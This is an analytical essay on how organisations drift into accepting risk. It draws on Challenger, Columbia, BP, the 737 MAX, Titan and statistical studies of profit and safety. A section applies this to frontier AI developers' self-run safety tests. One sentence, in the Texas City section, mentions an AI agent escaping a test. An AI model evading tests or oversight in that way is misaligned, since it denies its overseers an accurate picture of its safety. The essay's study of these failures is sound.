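If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 flights without a disaster is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.117. So even if the true loss rate had been about 12% per flight, NASA would have had a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. From that record, NASA could rule out only higher loss rates at 95% confidence.

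*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, recorded estimates of the risk ranging from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Twenty-four safe flights did little to show which figure was right, because such a run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

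The estimates that Feynman collected for the shuttle's main engines varied almost as much:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than NASA's own, so the disagreement was not only between engineers and managers. The flight record supports the more pessimistic figures for the shuttle as a whole. Of 135 flights, two ended in the loss of the shuttle. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the odds of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

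Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He also objected to the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third as deep as a ring could stand. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

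He found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. NASA's original rule limited an engine to half the time that two test engines had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, leaving no margin. It then stopped treating cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely, so by definition no engine had failed. Since this happened in a separate part of the programme, the managers responsible for the boosters can't have been the whole problem.

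### Columbia

NASA lost its second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts on 1 February 2003. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing. The damaged shuttle could not survive its return through the atmosphere.

Foam had been coming off on almost all space shuttle flights, and NASA did not fully understand why, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, which tolerated the foam loss without enough engineering justification. The Board considered NASA's culture as much to blame for the accident as the foam, and listed schedule pressure and years of tight resources among the causes.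 Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Challenger and Columbia investigations, heard "echoes" of the earlier accident.

The Columbia accident is the best evidence that drift toward accepting more risk can continue after the people involved have left, and even after a disaster that everyone remembers, in this case Challenger. But the Columbia board's report is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents.

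### Why people inside cannot see the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general model of how work drifts toward danger. He described work as bounded on three sides. The company goes out of business if work crosses the first boundary, the workload becomes more than people will accept if it crosses the second, and operation becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures therefore tend to push work toward the third. People constantly vary how they do their jobs and keep the variations that save money or effort, so the drift can happen without anyone planning it.

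A company can see its costs, and workers know when they are exhausted, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to see. Rasmussen blamed this partly on layered safeguards. When one of them lapses, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. What one person can safely do also depends on which other safeguards people elsewhere have already weakened.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had also moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth and put the crew under time pressure, which changed how they docked. People in different departments and companies made these decisions to save time or money, and none of them could see the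 whole situation. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary variation would probably have caused an accident later.

Rasmussen's model offers no way to measure how close a company is to the limit or how quickly it is moving. His evidence came largely from accidents, and investigators seldom study a company that drifted toward danger and then corrected itself. He attributed the accidents at Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to cost pressure in a competitive environment, although Chernobyl was a Soviet power station and had no competitors.

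He doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it, which requires someone to know where the limit is.

### Drift or calculation?

The rival explanation, which sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, is that managers knowingly trade safety for money or time. Parts of the Challenger story fit this model. In 1973 NASA gave Thiokol the booster contract mainly because its bid was the cheapest, although evaluators had ranked it last of four on design, development and verification. The commission concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation the night before the launch "in order to accommodate a major customer".

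*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The two explanations differ on whether the managers knew. If they did, they were gambling, but otherwise they may have sincerely believed the joints were safe. Vaughan denied that anyone was playing Russian roulette or engaged in calculated deviance, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, which quotes her book.

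Documents from before an accident are the best way to tell the explanations apart. If managers were calculating, their private papers might weigh a high estimate of the danger against the cost of delay, while the estimates they gave outsiders were lower. Under drift, the private and public estimates would be equally optimistic, and standards would loosen in small steps after each uneventful result. Testimony given afterwards is much weaker evidence, because managers who gambled have a strong reason to say they didn't know the danger. The commission found that correspondence from the time showed managers believed they had ample margin on the O-rings, which favours drift. However, Feynman could not tell whether management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was meant for insiders or outsiders.

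How an organisation responds to punishment is another test of whether it takes risks by calculation. If NASA had been calculating, what it suffered after Challenger should have made it permanently more careful. The loss of Columbia suggests that something besides calculation was at work, although 17 years had passed and many of the people had changed.

Both explanations can be true. Mulloy and his colleagues stood to lose far more from a disaster than from a delay, so launching made sense only if they thought a disaster was very unlikely. Four years of drift had convinced them that it was. On the last night, pressure from a customer may have been enough to lead them to launch because the danger already seemed small.

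### Is this happening at AI developers?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that conditions at frontier developers favour the same kind of drift. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so people who urge caution must win the argument against those who want speed. They call another mechanism false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes stricter standards harder to justify for the next model.

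Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a tester's findings may never affect the decision to release. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, similar to how Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Outsiders also struggle to check the developers' results because most of the necessary expertise is inside the companies.

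The evidence for these claims is uneven. The claim that developers test their own models is well documented. But for the claim that the burden of proof has reversed, Barkett and colleagues cite four works, three of which date from 2018 or earlier and discuss AI races in general. Those works can't show how executives at today's developers decide whether to release a model. The paper has nothing comparable to the commission's transcripts of what Lund and Mulloy said.

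The concept is also difficult to apply to AI developers. NASA had a written standard, that gas should not reach the O-rings, and investigators could measure each departure from it. AI developers have few such standards. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes the danger worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but a company that never had an adequate standard has a different problem from one that abandoned its standard step by step.

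The argument about false assurance is the most convincing, because it depends more on statistics than on what happens inside any company. By the same calculation as for the shuttle, ten model releases without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 26% per release. Even that assumes the releases are alike, whereas a new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked. A clean record is poor evidence about a rare failure that depends on a new ability. It is much better evidence about harms that could arise in any ordinary conversation, because a popular model has so many conversations that frequent problems would soon appear.

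Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly, show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. A full record of drift exists only after an accident. Until then, resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies don't prove drift, because they are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the timing of policy revisions could partly distinguish the two, since revisions caused by drift should follow competitors' moves, while those caused by learning should follow new safety findings.

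They also concede that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. The developers employ large safety teams, and some publish prominent warnings about their own technology. This difference matters, but awareness helps only if it reaches the people who make the decisions and affects what they decide. Boisjoly warned of the danger in writing six months before Challenger's launch, and the launch still went ahead.

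## What did commercial pressure do at BP, Boeing and OceanGate?

NASA had schedules and budgets to meet but no shareholders. BP, Boeing and OceanGate were businesses, and official investigators linked fatal accidents at all three to decisions about cost, speed or sales. The investigators' findings show how commercial pressure can weaken particular safeguards. They also include evidence of what managers knew at the time, which helps to distinguish risks they took deliberately from risks they gradually drifted into.

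### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contractors and injured 180 others. Operators had been restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The liquid should have been about six and a half feet deep, but by early afternoon it had reached 158 feet. The operators didn't know, because the gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. Its settings came from data sheets that nobody had updated since about 1975. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

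The liquid overflowed and reached a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency discharges and has a chimney open to the air. The drum overflowed too, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the chimney in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traced the accident's causes back to spending decisions in the 1990s, when the oil company Amoco owned the refinery. Soon after BP took over in a 1999 merger, its chief executive ordered refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%, according to a summary of the findings (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007). The refinery then cut the number of control-room operators for that area from two to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining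 operator a third unit to run. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. By the day of the accident, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

Cost also affected the blowdown drum, which was an unsafe design from the 1950s. A flare system, which catches liquid and burns off the vapour, was the safer alternative. Amoco replaced the drum with similar equipment in 1997, although its own standards called for something like a flare. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

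BP had plenty of warning about its Texas City refinery. In 2002 a new refinery manager found the equipment "in complete decline", and an internal report blamed a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Three workers died in two accidents at the site in 2004. That year executives challenged BP's refineries to cut their budgets by another 25%. A workforce survey found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and the refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

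### Why good injury figures misled BP

BP's executives could still point to a low injury rate. After the explosion, the company set up a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury figures for evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident.

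The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other harm that usually affects one worker at a time, and it depends on measures such as protective equipment and careful driving. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, and it depends on sound pipes, working alarms and well-designed equipment, among other things. A company can therefore improve one while the other gets worse.

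The standard American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1 has 20 such cases a year. If it also has an explosion once every 30 years, the danger of an explosion doesn't raise the rate in the other 29 years, so managers who look only at the rate get no warning. BP's version included deaths but counted each death the same as an injury, so even a fatal accident hardly changed it.

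BP could have gauged the risk of an explosion much better by tracking near misses than by counting people who slipped on stairs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same chimney, and most start-ups of the unit had produced dangerously high levels in the tower. BP investigated few of the releases and none of the abnormal start-ups. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it judged its safety by how rarely its chatbot gives an offensive answer, when the greater danger comes from an agent escaping a test.

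### How much of Texas City was about money?

BP rejected the claim that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman told the trade magazine EHS Today, for its article *CSB*, that the company's own investigation had not identified funding as a root cause. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money. The panel was not asked to investigate the causes of the explosion, so its finding does not clear the company.

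The evidence about staffing, training and the missing flare makes BP's position hard to accept. But some of the failures would have cost almost nothing to avoid. BP could have moved the trailers or cleared people out of them before the restart. A supervisor could have written an important instruction in the log book instead of giving it by telephone. A legally required study of the tower's relief valves was 13 years overdue, so the neglect began well before BP owned the site.

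The panel found an open, trusting atmosphere at BP's Cherry Point refinery, where employees could raise problems, but not at Texas City. Both refineries faced the same demands from BP's headquarters in London, so local management must have mattered as well. Even so, the panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries.

It is unclear how much BP's most senior executives understood. At least one member of the executive board received the worrying audits. But as reports moved up the company, managers combined the figures for different refineries, so the formal reports no longer showed the problems at a single site. Vaughan found the same kind of structural secrecy at NASA. The accident cost more than $1.5 billion, so deliberately trading safety for money would have been a very bad financial decision.

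The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, had also given BP little reason to worry. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died there and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it fined BP $21 million.

### What BP had learned by 2010

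On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for almost three months. Drilling was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. On the evening of the explosion, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed, seen abnormal pressure readings, and accepted an explanation that made them seem harmless.

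The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in 2011 that many of the decisions that increased the risk had also saved BP and its contractors time and money. It criticized BP for having no adequate system for checking whether a time-saving decision was safe, but did not claim that the companies had made these decisions to save money.

After Texas City, BP had spent heavily on making its refineries safer and introduced a new safety management system, but it had not applied that system to rigs that contractors owned. Offshore, it still took low injury figures as a sign of safety. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

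### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the decisions behind the crashes. Democratic staff wrote it without Republican co-authors, and its language is sometimes accusatory, but it relies largely on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

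Boeing's European rival Airbus had announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner that burned less fuel. One industry analyst estimated that Boeing could design a new aircraft for about $10 billion or put new engines on the 737 for about $3 billion. Boeing chose new engines. To make the aircraft attractive to airlines, it promised that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need training in a flight simulator. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option to buy another 191, so an FAA training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

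The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots pulled it back up. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

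The aim of avoiding simulator training affected several decisions about safety:

- In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".
- The same year, managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

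The last safeguard therefore depended on pilots recognising a fault in a system they had never heard of. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

### The regulator's representatives on Boeing's payroll

The FAA had too few staff to check every part of an airliner, so it let some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, approve work on its behalf. They knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a company survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

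At least four representatives knew about the simulator test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year, one of the representatives raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

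Boeing also reassured regulators by pointing to the good record of a similar system on its KC-46 military tanker. Kroll and colleagues observe that the MAX's version differed in important ways, so the tanker's record was weak evidence that the MAX's system was safe. NASA had made much the same error when it inferred from 24 safe flights that the next launch would be safe.

The FAA also had a chance to prevent the second crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An unfinished internal FAA review found that Boeing had broken no regulations in certifying MCAS. The committee's leaders took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

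### Calculation and ignorance at Boeing

Commercial pressure explains a good deal of Boeing's conduct. Its chief technical pilot wrote that the company "will not allow" simulator training "to happen", and later boasted to a colleague about how much money he had saved Boeing by talking airlines out of it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year, and prosecutors charged no senior executives.

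Boeing had plenty of money. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. The pressure came from what managers wanted to do with the money and from competition with Airbus. The cost of parts can't explain why Boeing relied on one sensor, because the aircraft already had a second.

Some employees hid information for commercial reasons, but the people who approved MCAS may not have known how dangerous it was. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version in 2016. He later told investigators that he had not known it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He had an obvious reason to say this, but his account fits how Boeing had organised the project, because he approved major design decisions without directly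 supervising any engineers.

Mistakes outside Boeing contributed too. A repair firm in Florida had supplied Lion Air with a faulty second-hand sensor. On the aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to stop MCAS. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, and the next crew, who died, never learned about the near miss.

### Did Boeing change?

Congress responded to the crashes with a law that ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel reported in February 2024 that senior managers and the rest of the workforce saw that culture very differently. Employees found the company's new safety procedures confusing, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had changed how the authorised representatives reported to managers, but the panel thought that managers could still pressure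 the representatives.

On 5 January 2024, weeks before the panel published its report, a plug covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not recorded its removal, so no inspector knew to check. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

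This accident was technically very different from the MCAS crashes, and the NTSB's statement of its cause did not mention cost or deadlines. It suggests that Boeing's safety problems extended beyond one piece of software, but it is weaker evidence that the pursuit of profit caused them. Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, had warned about production pressure as early as June 2018, before either crash. He told Congress that he had said the military would have stopped work in such conditions, and that a senior manager had replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

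### OceanGate's Titan

OceanGate was much smaller than BP or Boeing, with a few dozen employees. Its co-founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush, wanted to open the deep ocean to more people. He charged customers up to $250,000 for a trip to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023, OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded during a dive to the wreck, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

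Most deep-diving submersibles have a small metal sphere for the crew. OceanGate built its submersible, Titan, with a carbon-fibre cylinder, which was lighter and had room for more paying customers. Engineers had little experience of how carbon fibre behaves after repeated deep dives. That made outside checks more important, but OceanGate never had Titan certified by a classification society, an independent body that checks a vessel's design and construction. In 2019 the company argued publicly that bringing outsiders up to date on each new idea would slow innovation, and that most accidents at sea came from operators' mistakes.

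OceanGate relied instead on acoustic sensors to detect damage in the hull. In July 2022, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it returned from the Titanic, and the sensor data changed afterwards. Nobody with the power to stop the dives acted on this warning. In a report published in August 2025, the US Coast Guard's investigators criticised OceanGate for continuing to use the hull without a proper investigation.

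David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company a written list of safety concerns in January 2018, including doubts about the hull. OceanGate fired him. He filed a whistleblower complaint with OSHA, the company sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint in a settlement. The Coast Guard said that OSHA and the Coast Guard's own staff had missed an opportunity by failing to follow up his complaint. In March 2018, members of the submersible industry also drafted a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

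Money influenced OceanGate's decisions more directly in the period before Titan's last dive. The Coast Guard found that financial strain led the company to leave Titan outdoors through the preceding Canadian winter, and changes in temperature damaged the hull. OceanGate's former engineering director testified at the investigators' public hearing that the company had asked staff to go without pay for a time, and that he thought financial stress was compromising safety.

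But Rush piloted the submersible himself, so he seems to have believed in his design, and his position allowed him to dismiss people who did not. The Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had deliberately avoided regulators, including by using rules meant for scientific work, and had discouraged staff from raising concerns by threatening to fire them. It concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths, and would have recommended a criminal investigation had he survived. A manager can therefore sincerely believe that a product is safe and still work hard to prevent anyone from checking whether it is.

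### What the three cases have in common

In each case someone inside the company described the danger before the accident, and a commercial aim made it harder to act on the warning:

| Accident | Business pressure | Failed safeguard | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas City, 2005** | Repeated demands to cut refinery budgets by 25% | Alarms, trained staff and a safe way to release liquid | Internal audits and a plan that predicted a death |
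| **737 MAX, 2018 and 2019** | Competition with Airbus and a promise of no simulator training | Pilots' ability to respond, and independent certification | Employees' doubts about reliance on one sensor |
| **Titan, 2023** | Paying customers, a new design and a shortage of cash | Outside certification and hull monitoring | Lochridge's list of concerns, and the bang in 2022 |

Each company had a different relationship to regulation, which matters for anyone designing rules for AI developers. BP broke existing rules that the government hardly enforced. Boeing won approval from a regulator that had delegated much of the checking to Boeing itself. OceanGate arranged its business to avoid inspection. Stricter enforcement would probably have helped at Texas City, but it would have done much less about MCAS if the FAA's reviewers were right that Boeing had followed the rules.

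Investigators chose these cases because they ended in disaster, which limits what we can infer from them. Suppose nine in ten large companies cut their budgets at some point in a decade. About nine in ten disasters would then happen at companies that had cut their budgets, even if the cuts had no effect on safety. Warnings raise the same problem. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and a search of that many pages from almost any manufacturer would probably find some warnings from engineers.

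The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's U.S. refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale. This suggests that such weaknesses are much more common than the disasters they can cause. They can also last a long time. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the sites the panel had criticised 15 years earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City disaster, linked the two accidents.

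Finding out how much more often accidents happen at companies under heavy financial pressure requires statistics that include the companies where nothing went wrong.

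## Does the pursuit of profit make companies less safe?

Some of the best evidence comes from airlines. In the United States, even privately held airlines must disclose their financial results, and federal investigators record every accident, so researchers can compare airlines that had accidents with those that didn't.

### Airline finances and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents the following year. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. After allowing for factors such as flight length, experience and the general improvement in safety over time, she found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At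 the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Profitable airlines may have fewer accidents only because some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline's more and less profitable years, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. It seemed strongest at the smaller airlines. She found no clear effect at the largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily in a bad year. She also found no rise in accidents after 1978, when the government stopped controlling routes and fares and airlines had to compete harder.

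Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in later data on 133 American airlines, covering 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. The university reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were very close to its financial target, and became 7% less likely for every 10% that results were above or below it. A manager who is just short of a target can reach it by saving a little money or time, whereas one who is far above or below it has less to gain. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety spending to hit a target, and thought people took the extra risks without realising it.

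Low profits may also affect different parts of an airline in opposite ways. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones* describes research suggesting that senior managers become more cautious about buying aircraft when profits are low, because they know an accident could put the company out of business. Managers further down, who are less aware of the danger, may meanwhile be cutting costs elsewhere.

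These effects are modest. A 7% change in the accident rate explains almost none of the 42-fold gap that James Reason found between the world's airlines.

### Debt, cash and earnings targets

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records for individual workplaces in many industries with the finances of the listed companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's ratio of debt to assets, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. That is larger than existing estimates of how much a fine from an OSHA inspection reduces injuries.

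Debt might only be a sign of something else that causes injuries, such as heavy machinery, which is dangerous to work with and easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to their safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Companies that gained cash tended to have fewer injuries than similar companies, and those that lost cash tended to have more. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The result for each event has other possible explanations, but it is hard to think of one that fits all three.

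The rest of the evidence is less consistent. In the full data, the link between cash and injuries disappeared in comparisons of each workplace with itself over time. An earlier, smaller study even found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, although a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

Safety spending is easy for a company short of money to cut, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links higher injury rates to the cost-cutting that creditors impose after a company breaks the terms of a loan.

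A company with plenty of cash can still be under pressure from the stock market. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, since these were the most likely to have strained to do so. Their article *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that these companies had injury rates about 12% higher than others. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts this at about one worker in 24 injured, compared with one in 27. Among the companies that met or only just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where workers were producing more.

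The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. Managers apparently pay more attention to injuries that are expensive. Caskey and Ozel had data from 868 companies but left out regulated ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, so their result may not apply to industries where an outside body checks safety.

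Attention from investors is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, and managers at those companies were more likely to discuss safety when presenting financial results. This suggests that analysts can press companies about safety as well as profit.

### When profit-seeking owners take over

Evidence from American nuclear power suggests that the profit motive does not by itself make companies less safe. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities, whose regulated prices covered their costs, to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets and so had a stronger interest in profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed with utilities. Safety appeared to improve after the change in ownership,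 on measures that included fires, unplanned changes in power and workers' exposure to radiation. The reactors also generated more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had a strong reason to avoid safety problems. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day of operation was very profitable, and a safety problem could lead the regulator to shut it down. A utility lost less from an outage under the old system.

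In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered errors in Hausman's data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement in unplanned shutdowns, which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in 2019. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result would mean that competition made little difference, not that it made reactors more dangerous. But meltdowns are too rare for either side to have measured their risk. Hausman also warned that the original result depended on a strict regulator and might not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

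Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of 244 publicly traded American companies. After the buyouts, injury rates fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

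Heavier borrowing should have pushed injuries up, and injuries did fall less after buyouts that used more debt. Because they still fell overall, something else must have outweighed the effect of debt. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell most at companies that, before the buyout, had many analysts following them or shareholders who traded frequently. Cohn and colleagues cautiously suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from short-term targets.

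Private equity ownership had a very different effect on nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 4.2 million short-stay patients in American nursing homes, including 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by 2% after a buyout. But this hid some of the harm, because the homes had started to admit healthier patients after they were bought. Patients tend to choose a home close to where they live, so the study used distance to separate the effect of the home from the effect of the patient's health. It estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by 11%.

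Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after the buyouts, while interest payments more than tripled. The government provides three-quarters of a typical home's revenue, and patients are often too ill to judge their care or move elsewhere. An owner can therefore let care get worse without losing much income. The study could not fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and some patients did slightly better.

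The closest evidence on rare disasters comes from coal mining. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American mines, some of which passed between private owners and companies listed on the stock market. When a listed company took over a mine, violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by almost 57%, and deaths rose sharply. Miners produced 13% more coal per hour, and safety worsened mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. There was no such increase in the violations most likely to cause an accident, so the new owners were taking more of the risks that usually do no harm, rather than being reckless in general.

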